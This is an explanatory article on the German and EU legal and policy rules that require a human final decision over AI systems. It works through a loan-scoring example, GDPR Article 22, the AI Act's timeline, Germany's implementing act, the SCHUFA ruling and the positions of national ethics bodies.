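# Human final decisions over AI systems in German and European policy

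## The rules and terms a reader needs

A human final decision (in German, *Letztentscheidung*) means that a person, not an AI system, settles the outcome of a case. German and European policymakers demand this for AI in public offices, courts, hospitals and workplaces, usually with some version of the formula that AI may advise but people must decide. The law behind this demand is spread across several EU acts, including one whose most relevant duties do not apply yet, and German statutes that differ from field to field.

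### A rejected loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of 15,000 euros. An AI system processes her income and payment history and gives her a score of 41 out of 100. The bank's rule is to lend from 50 upwards. An employee opens the file, sees the score, signs the rejection and opens the next file. Who decided? The employee's name is on the letter. The bank's management chose the cut-off. The 41 came from the system, though, and if nobody at the bank ever departs from the score, then the 41 settled the matter. (A job application works the same way, with a recruiter in place of the bank clerk.)

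A reader can't answer the question from the signature alone, because it would look the same in very different situations. Changing the facts a little at a time introduces the terms that lawyers and researchers use for these situations.

Suppose the employee reads the payslips, notices that the woman has just moved to a better-paid job, and is free to lend to her despite her score of 41. The score is then **decision support**, an AI output, such as a score, ranking or draft, that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. If the system instead sends the rejection overnight and nobody looks at the file, that is a **solely automated decision**, one with legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. If the woman complains and a second employee with the power to grant the loan reviews her file, she has obtained **human intervention**, a remedy that follows an automated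 decision.

**Human oversight** is the EU AI Act's requirement that people can understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk AI system, meaning a system in a use or product that the Act subjects to its strictest requirements short of a ban. It is the term most easily mistaken for deciding. The rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, but it does not oblige anyone to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification. The bank could have staff who are trained to watch the scoring system and can switch it off, but nobody who reads this woman's file.

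Two more terms describe what can go wrong when a person does sign. **Rubber-stamping** means approving an AI output without examining it. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An employee who signs 200 rejections an hour is rubber-stamping. Another employee might spend ten minutes on the file, see that the payslips contradict the score, and conclude that the score must reflect something the payslips don't show. That may well be automation bias. Giving staff more time per file should reduce rubber-stamping, but it may do little about automation bias.

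### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Another set of labels describes where in the process a person stands. A person *in the loop*, such as the bank employee who signs, approves each case before anything happens. A person *on the loop* watches the system and can step in. In this case, the system grants and rejects loans by itself, while a team monitors the figures and halts it if, say, rejections suddenly double. A person *in command* decides whether the bank uses the system at all and, if so, for which loans and with what cut-off.

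A bank can fill all of these positions at once, but only the person in the loop deals with the applicant's own case, so a human final decision in the strict sense requires someone in that position. The managers in command, who set the line at 50, may still have decided more outcomes in one meeting than the employee does in a year of signing. A person in that position counts as in the loop regardless of how much effort they put in, so the term also covers the employee with 200 rejections an hour.

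When a policy document promises that "humans remain in control", it is worth checking which of these positions is meant, because a promise that someone is in command is much easier to keep than a promise that someone examines every file.

### The layers of law

The rules come from the European Union, from the German federation and from the sixteen German states.

EU law comes mainly in two forms. A *regulation* applies directly, without national legislation. The AI Act is a regulation, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (Article 113, closing sentence). A bank in Frankfurt therefore has to follow it without waiting for a German statute, and it takes precedence over any German statute that conflicts with it. A *directive* sets a result that each member state must reach through its own laws. Until a state has passed those laws, people there usually cannot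 rely on the directive against a private company.

Three EU acts matter most here.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 sets a general rule against solely automated decisions, with exceptions. Changes to the GDPR are under negotiation. Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They were then heading into talks with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

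The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each level. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or places it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it under their own authority. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers, and regulates, among other things, the software that manages them. It came into force on 1 December 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Platform-based work in Germany*. In a question to the government in spring 2026, members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, pointed out that the labour ministry had not yet produced a draft law.

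German law applies where these acts leave room for national rules. The federal parliament legislates on matters such as employment and the procedures of federal authorities. The states have their own laws on schools, the police and the procedures of state authorities. Whether an official may leave a decision to a machine can therefore depend on the level of government they work for.

### When the AI Act applies

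The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. In July 2026 the EU moved several of the dates with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the amending law.

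| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their supervising authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; start of enforcement for the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
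| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The 2027 and 2028 rows matter most for human decisions. Annex III is the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Its original date was 2 August 2026, according to SAIG's overview of the deadlines. Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk and the entire human oversight requirement. So in December 2026 the AI Act does not yet require the bank or its software supplier to make human oversight of the scoring system possible, but the GDPR already binds the bank.

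The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the further delay by saying that compliance was more burdensome than expected, because the national authorities and the technical standards that providers were supposed to work from were both late.

They also kept a transitional rule for high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the relevant date. The Act's rules apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. It is hard to tell how widely this exemption will apply in practice, because that depends on what counts as a significant change, and suppliers revise AI systems often. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design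 changes.

The AI literacy duty, which affects the quality of human review, already applies, but in a weaker form than before. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support its development. The employer of the person reviewing loan files can now meet the duty by offering training, without ensuring that the person knows enough.

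### Germany's implementing act

An EU regulation is valid without a national law, but someone has to enforce it. The Bundestag passed the German government's bill for this purpose, number 21/4594, in a final vote on 11 June 2026, with changes made in committee and an added resolution, according to the official minutes of the Bundestag (2026). In the same sitting it rejected a motion from the Greens to speed up implementation and two from the Left party, one on the social risks of AI and one against automated biometric recognition in public spaces.

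On 10 July the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, allowed the law to pass. In its resolution on the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it decided not to call the committee that mediates between the two chambers. The law appeared in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), on 28 July and took effect the next day. Its core is the KI-MIG, an act on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. The EU deadline for naming authorities had passed almost a year earlier, so Germany contributed to the delay whose effects the Omnibus was meant to reduce.

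The KI-MIG assigns the authorities that supervise compliance with the AI Act, sets up support for innovation and provides for fines. It doesn't cover whether a person must make a particular decision, such as whether to grant a loan. That question falls under the GDPR, the AI Act and the law of each field.

By default that is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It is the contact point for the AI Act and the central office for complaints, and its remit includes certain AI systems in the management of workers, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on the day the law took effect. The exceptions are considerable:

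- The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI systems of banks and insurers that are directly connected with regulated financial business. The loan score falls to BaFin. If the same bank used AI to screen its own job applicants, that system would presumably fall to the Bundesnetzagentur.
- Where EU product safety law already has a supervising authority, that authority also takes on the AI in the product.
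- When public bodies of the states use AI, each state's own law determines the supervisor.
- For law enforcement, migration, border control and the courts, the law creates an independent three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. Its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, and they may not take instructions from anyone.
- Against federal tax authorities the Bundesnetzagentur can act only in agreement with the finance ministry. If the two do not agree within the time the agency has set, the case passes to the ministry.

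That last arrangement is odd because the ministry that heads the federal tax administration can end up supervising that administration's AI by withholding its agreement.

The woman with the rejected loan can send a complaint about a breach of the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur without first working out which authority is responsible. The Bundesnetzagentur must forward it to the right authority and tell her which one that is. If her complaint is that the bank broke the GDPR, she can send it to a data protection authority. The supervisors under the KI-MIG must involve the data protection authorities in matters that affect those authorities' work.

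One fine in the KI-MIG comes close to her situation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in it. Under the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, a deployer who fails to provide that explanation in fields that include employment and credit risks a fine of up to 50,000 euros. The classification of these systems as high-risk only applies from 2 December 2027, so the fine probably covers few cases before then. Public authorities are exempt from this fine and the KI-MIG's other fines. A supervisor that finds a breach at a public body must normally notify the office above that body and give it time to comment before taking measures.

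## Why people are meant to decide, and how policy documents say it

Article 22 GDPR comes closest to a general legal rule that people must decide. The broader formula, in which AI advises and a person makes the final decision, comes mostly from government strategies, expert reports and ethics opinions. These documents are not legally binding, but ministries and lawmakers draw on them. The documents rarely explain what makes a decision "final", a word that can mean at least four things.

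### Four things "final" can mean

Suppose a city has 40 daycare places and 300 applications. Software ranks the children by need. An official then signs 40 acceptances and 260 rejections. Under the city's rules, no letter is valid without her signature, so she has the *formal authority to sign*.

She has nothing else, although on paper she made 300 final decisions that morning. The software locks the ranking, so she lacks the *power to change the outcome*. Her screen shows a name, a rank and a signature box, but not the parents' working hours or their letter about a grandmother who has fallen ill, so she has no *independent view of the case*. When a father complains, the head of department defends the ranking. Nobody asks the official why she turned his daughter down, and she couldn't explain it if they did, so she has no *answerability* either.

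The other three can also exist without one another. If the city unlocks the ranking but still shows the official only names and ranks, she can swap two children but has no grounds for doing so. If it shows her the full files but keeps the ranking locked, she may spot a wrong rejection and have to sign it anyway. If it changes nothing except to discipline her whenever a rejection turns out to be unlawful, accountability would look stricter from outside, but she would be answering for outcomes she can neither assess nor change.

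### What the governments and expert groups wrote

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) makes its clearest commitment to human decisions in its passage on the police, the intelligence services and the military. AI may supply them with information, for instance by recognising people in large data sets, but their staff will continue to appraise that information and make the decisions based on it. The word "appraise" implies that staff form an independent view as well as sign off. Other passages give people a smaller role. For fully automated decisions, the government pointed to the right to have a person review the result afterwards. In education and nursing care, it wanted skilled staff to be able to check an AI system's work easily and correct it if necessary. These are three different roles, and none of the passages defines when a person counts as having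 decided.

Two years later, the German Federal Government (2020) updated the strategy. For public administration, it called for traceable and verifiable decisions, transparency and non-discrimination, and mentioned that individuals might in some cases opt out. These demands differ from requiring a person to decide, because citizens can trace and verify a decision that no person made if the records are good enough. In policing, the government wanted a check in each specific use case on whether and how AI was compatible with fundamental rights. It did not define a final human decision there or assert a general requirement for one.

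The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI was more precise and more sceptical about the role of people. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) made human agency and oversight the first of seven requirements and defined three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The group wrote that the ability to intervene in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Where people can exercise less oversight, it wanted more testing and stricter governance. The guidelines don't define a final decision or require one in every case.

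The Bundestag's Study Commission on AI, a body of members of parliament and outside experts, presented its final report in October 2020, with human-centred AI as its guiding idea. That phrase describes whose interests a system should serve. It doesn't define who decides, since a daycare ranking could serve families very well without any official looking at a file.

The current federal government has still not defined a final decision. The coalition agreement that CDU, CSU and SPD presented in April 2025 treats AI largely as a matter of investment and computing capacity, including a programme for 100,000 graphics processors. The KI-MIG doesn't define the term either. Recital 61 of the EU AI Act uses wording close to the German formula, but it concerns judges.

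### The Data Ethics Commission's types and levels

Two German advisory bodies did more to work out what human involvement means. The federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to develop ethical benchmarks and recommendations. In its opinion, the commission sorted decisions by how the work is divided between person and machine (Data Ethics Commission, 2019).

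An *algorithm-based* decision is a human decision that rests wholly or partly on information from an algorithm. The daycare official would make one if she read each file and treated the software's need score as one consideration among several. An *algorithm-driven* decision is still a human decision, but the algorithm's output influences it so strongly that the person is less able to decide in practice. When the official signs the locked ranking, she makes at best a decision of this type. An *algorithm-determined* decision takes effect automatically, without a human decision being required in the individual case, as when the software sends out the letters itself.

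The algorithm-driven type is the most useful of these, because it gives a name to decisions that are human mainly in form. The German version of Datenethikkommission (2019) refers to the *tatsächlicher Entscheidungsspielraum*, the room for decision that a person really has. A decision can therefore fall into this category even if a person has formal authority over it. But the definition sets no threshold. If an official departs from the ranking in 3 cases out of 300, she may have little room to decide, or the ranking may simply be good, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

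The commission recommended safeguards even for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven systems, where an official still signs the decision, because these systems can influence outcomes almost as strongly as fully automatic ones. It also wanted to replace the prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22 GDPR with a more flexible regime that depends on risk. Both proposals put less weight on whether a person makes the final decision than the popular formula that a human must decide.

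To measure risk, the commission proposed five levels of *criticality*, meaning a system's potential for harm.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the commission proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | For example, a published risk assessment, transparency duties, checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, for example, approval before use |
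| 4 | Serious | In addition, for example, a live interface through which supervisors can monitor the system continuously |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

A system's level depends on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Severity covers the rights at stake and the number of people affected. Likelihood depends on the algorithm's role in the decision, how complex the decision is, and whether anyone can reverse its effects. A system's type therefore doesn't determine its level. A library system that sends automatic reminders makes algorithm-determined decisions but would presumably be at level 1. Software that steers social workers towards taking a child from its parents leaves the decision to people but might still belong at level 4.

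The Data Ethics Commission's measures in the table include disclosure, licensing, supervision and bans, but no human final decision. The Commission recommended an EU regulation based on this scheme. The AI Act later sorted systems by risk as well.

### The Ethics Council's test of authorship

The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the government and parliament, wrote *Humans and Machines* (2023) at the request of the president of the Bundestag. The report's central question is whether handing a task to a machine expands or diminishes human *authorship*. The council uses this term to mean people's capacity to originate their actions, act for reasons and take responsibility for what they do.

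Applying the test means asking first how far the machine replaces something people used to do, and then whether each affected group's options grow or shrink. In the daycare office, the software may expand the official's authorship by saving her days of sorting and showing her patterns she would have missed, but it may diminish the parents' authorship if they can no longer explain their situation to anyone. The council's examples include an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. Critics objected that it put the goals of a restrictive fiscal policy ahead of each person's need for help.

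The test is good at showing who loses when efficiency improves. It is less good at settling cases where one group gains and another loses, because the council doesn't say how to weigh the gains against the losses. The council asks for particular attention to vulnerable and disadvantaged groups, but this helps in the daycare case only if someone can identify which of the 300 families belong to such groups. The council sets a firmer limit on replacing people, ruling out complete replacement wherever a task's purpose requires a personal encounter.

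In *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, the council's chair, Alena Buyx (2023), presented the opinion and summed up its overall result in the simple-sounding rule that AI must not replace people. She immediately added that applying the rule was anything but trivial, because one has to look closely at how far AI replaces people in each field and who is affected.

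Of these texts, the same opinion comes closest to defining a human final decision. The German Ethics Council wants a person at the end of any technical process who is "equipped with the power of decision" and is able and obliged to take responsibility for the decision. This person must be able to change the outcome and must answer for it. She arguably also needs an independent view, because it is hard to see how someone could take responsibility for a case she knows nothing about. The daycare official does not meet this definition, even though she gave 300 signatures.

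The council also saw that, through automation bias, a system introduced as decision support can gradually come to make the decisions without anyone having chosen to remove the human from that role. As a possible remedy for public authorities, the council suggested examining a reversed duty to give reasons, under which officials would have to justify following a recommendation instead of justifying a departure from it. Agreeing with the system is usually the easier option at present. The reversal would make agreeing require more work, although officials with many files might soon reuse the same justification.

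Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology and a member of the council, expressed its position more bluntly. "We insist that humans continue to have the last word," he said in the university statement by Monika Landgraf (2023), *We insist that people continue to have the last word*. He worried particularly about automation bias and the gradual loss of autonomy it could cause. In the same statement, he accepted that even delegating decisions completely to AI systems can serve human autonomy, provided that there is no discrimination and the human side of the individual case is not lost. He ruled out machines deciding people's fates without expert human control, and he called for an assessment of each application. His "last word" therefore can't mean human approval of every decision, and seems closer to control over which decisions people delegate and on what conditions, with a stricter standard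 where someone's fate is at stake.

### Dignity

The oldest argument for a human decision has its legal anchor in Article 1 of the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. Someone who settles a person's case by calculation alone, without anyone considering that person, treats her as a mere object.
3. So in decisions that weigh heavily on someone's life, a person must consider her case.

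The first premise goes back to Kant's principle that one must never use a human being merely as a means. German constitutional lawyers know it as the object formula, after the jurist Günter Dürig. The German Ethics Council offers some support for the second premise. It argued that when authorities put software in charge of assigning social services, people become the objects of the software's "decisions" while the system acts as if it were the subject. Orwat's *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde* likewise counts violations of dignity among the risks of sorting people by algorithm.

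The second premise would also condemn routine administration, because offices have always processed people by rule. A clerk who adds up points from a printed table and sends a rejection considers the applicant no more than software does, and few people think that an automatically calculated tax bill degrades the taxpayer. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court conceded in a 1970 judgment on wiretapping that people are quite often mere objects of the law, in the sense that they must comply whatever their own interests are. It concluded that the formula can only indicate a direction. The Data Ethics Commission did not include automated decisions in its examples of what dignity prohibits, which were total digital monitoring and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion.

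A narrower version of the dignity argument survives this objection. Predicting that someone will neglect her child, unlike calculating her pension from contribution years, is a judgment about her as a person, and she has a strong claim to be heard by someone who can understand her reply. But a human can also hear her and intervene after an automated decision. The dignity argument therefore supports a right to reach a human being more strongly than a requirement that a human make every final decision, and it does not support having someone sign a decision without reviewing the case.

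### Responsibility

A second argument is that someone must answer for a decision that harms a person. The German Ethics Council reasoned that only natural persons can bear moral responsibility, because only they can influence the world in an active, purposeful and controlled way. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and vice-chair of the council, said at Buyx's press conference that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them. If a machine decides a case, then, no one is responsible for the decision, so a person has to make it.

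The last step causes difficulty because someone can answer for an outcome without having decided the individual case. A carmaker answers for a faulty brake that no employee inspected, and the head of the daycare department could answer for a ranking she approved in the spring. The council itself assigned responsibility to the people behind a system in their different roles, sometimes within an institution. It describes responsibility in terms of who answers to whom, before which authority, for what and under which norm, and none of this requires the responsible party to have handled the file.

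The sharper objection is that the person who makes the final decision may be held responsible for failures that are someone else's fault. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of a complex automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

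One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and coolant was escaping. A light on the control panel showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the panel's designers had given the operators no direct indicator of the valve's position. Elish found a similar pattern in the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disengaged after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Because of automation, they had little practice doing so in such conditions.

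In administrative decisions, the objection counts against trying to solve the problem by adding an official's signature. An authority that buys a poor ranking system and the company that supplies it both have an interest in having an official make the final decision, because they can then tell parents that the official was the one who decided if something goes wrong. Yet by the council's standard, the daycare official is not responsible, since she had no controlled influence over the result.

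The council's definition answers this objection because it requires that the person both can and must take responsibility. The objection does defeat a weaker version of the rule, in which an organisation names a responsible person but gives her neither the information nor the power to act. That version deserves the most suspicion because it is also the easiest to write into a procedure manual.

### Judgment in the individual case

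The remaining argument concerns the quality of the decision itself:

1. A statistical forecast describes what happened to people with similar characteristics.
2. A fair decision depends on the circumstances of this person, including ones that the data leave out.
3. Only a person can recognise those circumstances and give them their proper weight.
4. So a person should decide.

Judith Simon, a spokesperson for the council's working group on the subject, said at Buyx's press conference that even if software predicts with 99 percent probability that somebody will commit a crime, we can never know whether the person in front of us is among the one percent who won't. The council therefore accepted forecasts as an aid but not as a definitive assessment of a case, and it wanted case-by-case decisions to remain possible.

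The best reply is that human judgment doesn't close Simon's gap either. An experienced caseworker also generalises from people she has seen before, but without attaching a percentage. Suppose the software misjudges 10 applicants in every 1,000 and caseworkers misjudge 60. An applicant who wants the right result, and knows nothing that sets her apart from the others, should prefer the software. She gains nothing from being misjudged individually. Whether software makes fewer mistakes varies by task, but in some studies AI outperforms the people who review it.

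The third premise has also become harder to defend. It is convincing for a score calculated from a dozen data fields, which can't reflect the letter about the sick grandmother because nobody entered it. But a language model can process the letter with the rest of the file. The German Ethics Council held that existing AI systems lacked the understanding that judgment requires. That may be right philosophically, but whether a caseworker or a model will more often notice that the letter matters is a separate question.

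The reply doesn't refute the case for human judgment on questions that aren't predictions. Even if Simon's 99 percent is exactly correct, it doesn't settle whether the state may restrict the freedom of someone who has done nothing yet, or how many wrongly restricted people would be too many. The council made a related point when it insisted that people must evaluate correlations normatively and decide how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable. An accuracy figure also can't determine whether a grandmother's illness should count for more than a parent's night shifts.

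Even so, someone has to answer that question only where the rules leave it open. If the city council has fixed the weights for illness and night work and allowed no exceptions, an official who reads the letter can check whether the software recorded it correctly, but she has no discretion in how to weigh it.

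## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

Article 22 GDPR restricts decisions in which no person takes a real part, but it does not require a person to make every final decision. A bank therefore has to know whether the employee who signs its rejections takes a real part in them. If the bank gets this wrong, it risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

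### The parts of Article 22

The article applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing of personal data, and it has a legal effect on the person concerned or affects her in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as how reliably she pays her bills.

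Cancelling a contract or denying housing benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan usually doesn't, because the applicant had no right to the money, but it can stop her from buying a car she needs for work. A GDPR recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the law's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. An automated film recommendation would normally fall outside Article 22.

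The text gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which sounds as if they had to object first. The Court of Justice of the EU reads it as a prohibition in principle. The woman with the score of 41 is protected without doing anything, and a bank that refuses her automatically needs one of these exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her.
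- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- She has explicitly consented.

Germany has used the second exception for insurance. For example, Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers settle a claim automatically if the customer gets what she asked for. Statutes that allow automated administrative acts rely on the same exception.

A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to state her view and to contest the decision. These rights do not entitle her to the loan, and a second employee may listen to her account of the new job, look at the payslips and refuse again. Where a statute authorises the decision, that statute must provide the safeguards. The article is stricter about sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, for which the bank would need explicit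 consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Taking a real part

Under guidelines on automated decisions and profiling that the European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. A bank could not avoid the word "solely" by paying someone to press a key before each letter goes out. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

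This test requires two of the things that "final" can mean, the power to change the outcome and an independent view of the case. A signature alone does not satisfy it. The test does not require answerability, so an employee could pass it even if nobody would ever ask her to justify a refusal. It also requires competence, because an employee who doesn't know what a score of 41 measures has no sound basis for departing from it.

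The guidelines do not bind the courts. They also leave many cases between human and fully automated decisions unsettled, such as when an employee has full authority to lend and opens every document in the file, but spends only eight seconds on each.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It holds data on most adults in the country and sells lenders a score for the probability that a person will pay as agreed. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose which data it had used and how it had weighted them, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual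 partners made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. When the commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court answered that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

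The Court examined the three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it was profiling. The question of effect was harder, because it is the lender who refuses the loan. The Court relied here on the Wiesbaden court, which had found that lenders refused applicants with a poor score in almost all cases, although a good score did not guarantee a loan. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

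The Court adopted this reading out of concern about a gap in protection. If the score only prepared a decision made by the bank, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of an automated decision, because it would not have made one. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at it. The Court avoided this gap by attributing the decision to SCHUFA, which has the information.

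SCHUFA had in effect relied on the formula that the machine advises and people decide. The Court held that an automated decision can already exist before a bank employee opens the file. The judgment does not refute the formula for the banks, since no bank was a party and the Court did not hold that bank employees had taken no part in the refusals. A bank employee may therefore have decided about the loan even if SCHUFA had already made a solely automated decision about the same applicant.

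SCHUFA may calculate the same score in the same way for a lender that follows it blindly and for one that also checks every applicant's payslips, but under the Court's test only the first calculation is an Article 22 decision. The agency's duties therefore depend on conduct that it doesn't control and may not know about. SCHUFA said after the judgment that, according to customer feedback, most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is accurate, a large share of its scores fall outside Article 22. An applicant who wants to dispute SCHUFA's account would need to know how often her bank lends to people with poor scores, and banks don't publish that.

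### One loan in three set-ups

The example of the 15,000-euro loan, where the applicant scores 41 and the cut-off is 50, shows which decisions count as made by a machine alone. In the first case, the bank calculates the score itself.

If the system refuses everyone below 50 and sends the letters, the refusal is a solely automated decision. The managers set a general rule when they chose the cut-off, but they didn't consider this woman's application. The bank needs an exception, most likely the one for contracts, and must offer her human intervention. If she complains and an employee reopens her file, the original refusal is still a solely automated decision.

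Suppose an employee signs each letter and follows the score in 98 of 100 cases. If she sees only the score, or isn't allowed to lend to applicants who score below 50, she has no real influence, and under the authorities' guidelines the refusals remain solely automated. If she reads the payslips each time and usually finds the score about right, the bank has a good argument that a person decided. As with the daycare ranking, the rate of agreement alone doesn't determine whether a decision was solely automated.

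The law is least clear about an employee who reads the file but gives the score so much weight that little else could outweigh it. She arguably passes the guidelines' test, but she also draws strongly on the score, which in the SCHUFA case was enough for the score itself to count as the decision. It is uncertain whether the Court's reasoning applies when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, because the Court developed it for a case where two organisations split these tasks and the applicant would otherwise have been left with a gap in protection. A bank that calculates its own scores has all the information needed to explain them. A court could therefore reasonably ask only whether the employee's involvement was meaningful, but it could just as reasonably hold that a score which settles nearly every case is the decision, whoever calculated it.

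In the last set-up, the employee reopens the file before any letter goes out. She notices the applicant's better-paid job, is free to approve the loan and considers doing so. Whatever she decides, the decision is not solely automated. The applicant therefore has no right under Article 22 to contest the result or have another person review it, as she would if the system alone had refused her overnight.

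If the bank buys the score from an agency, the agency's position must be assessed separately. When refusals are automatic, the agency's score is itself an Article 22 decision, and the same is very likely true if an employee nearly always follows it. When the employee reopens the file, the score should fall outside Article 22, because this employee did not rely on it heavily. But the Court based its answer on what lenders generally do with poor scores. If general practice is the test, the agency may have made an automated decision about this woman even though the bank's employee considered her case properly.

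The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 makes some of these distinctions less important for consumer loans. Under its rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can demand human intervention whenever the check of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the sole basis. She can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. She has these rights whether the employee follows the score in 98 cases or reopens the file.

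### The explanation owed

Whether Article 22 applies also affects what the applicant can find out. Under Article 15 GDPR, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In 2023, the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros after it automatically rejected a customer's credit card application and would not tell him what had counted against him. The customer had a high regular income and a good credit record. When he asked why he had been rejected, the bank described its scoring procedure only in general terms.

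In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what such information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She obtained a ruling that the agency owed her an explanation, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so because it thought the agency had already provided enough information.

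The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation is not enough, because the person could not work out from either why she got her result. It may be acceptable to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the outcome. In the loan example, the bank might write that with 300 euros more in monthly income her score would have been 52.

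A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This considerably weakens SCHUFA's answer to OQ, but it only helps people whose case falls under Article 22. If an employee really decided about the loan, this part of Article 15 does not clearly give the applicant a right to an explanation of the score. Article 86 of the AI Act, which also covers human decisions, will fill part of that gap once the high-risk rules apply.

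### Germany's scoring law

If a score can count as an automated decision, the agency that calculates it also needs an exception. In the SCHUFA case, the obvious candidate was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It allows businesses to use a score for decisions about contracts if, among other conditions, the score is based on a scientifically recognised statistical method and not on address data alone.

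The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left it to that court to decide. The doubts are understandable because section 31 regulates how businesses use a score, whereas the decision now lay in calculating it. The section also contains no right to human intervention or to contest the result, although a law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice said that if section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and infringing the prohibition in Article 22.

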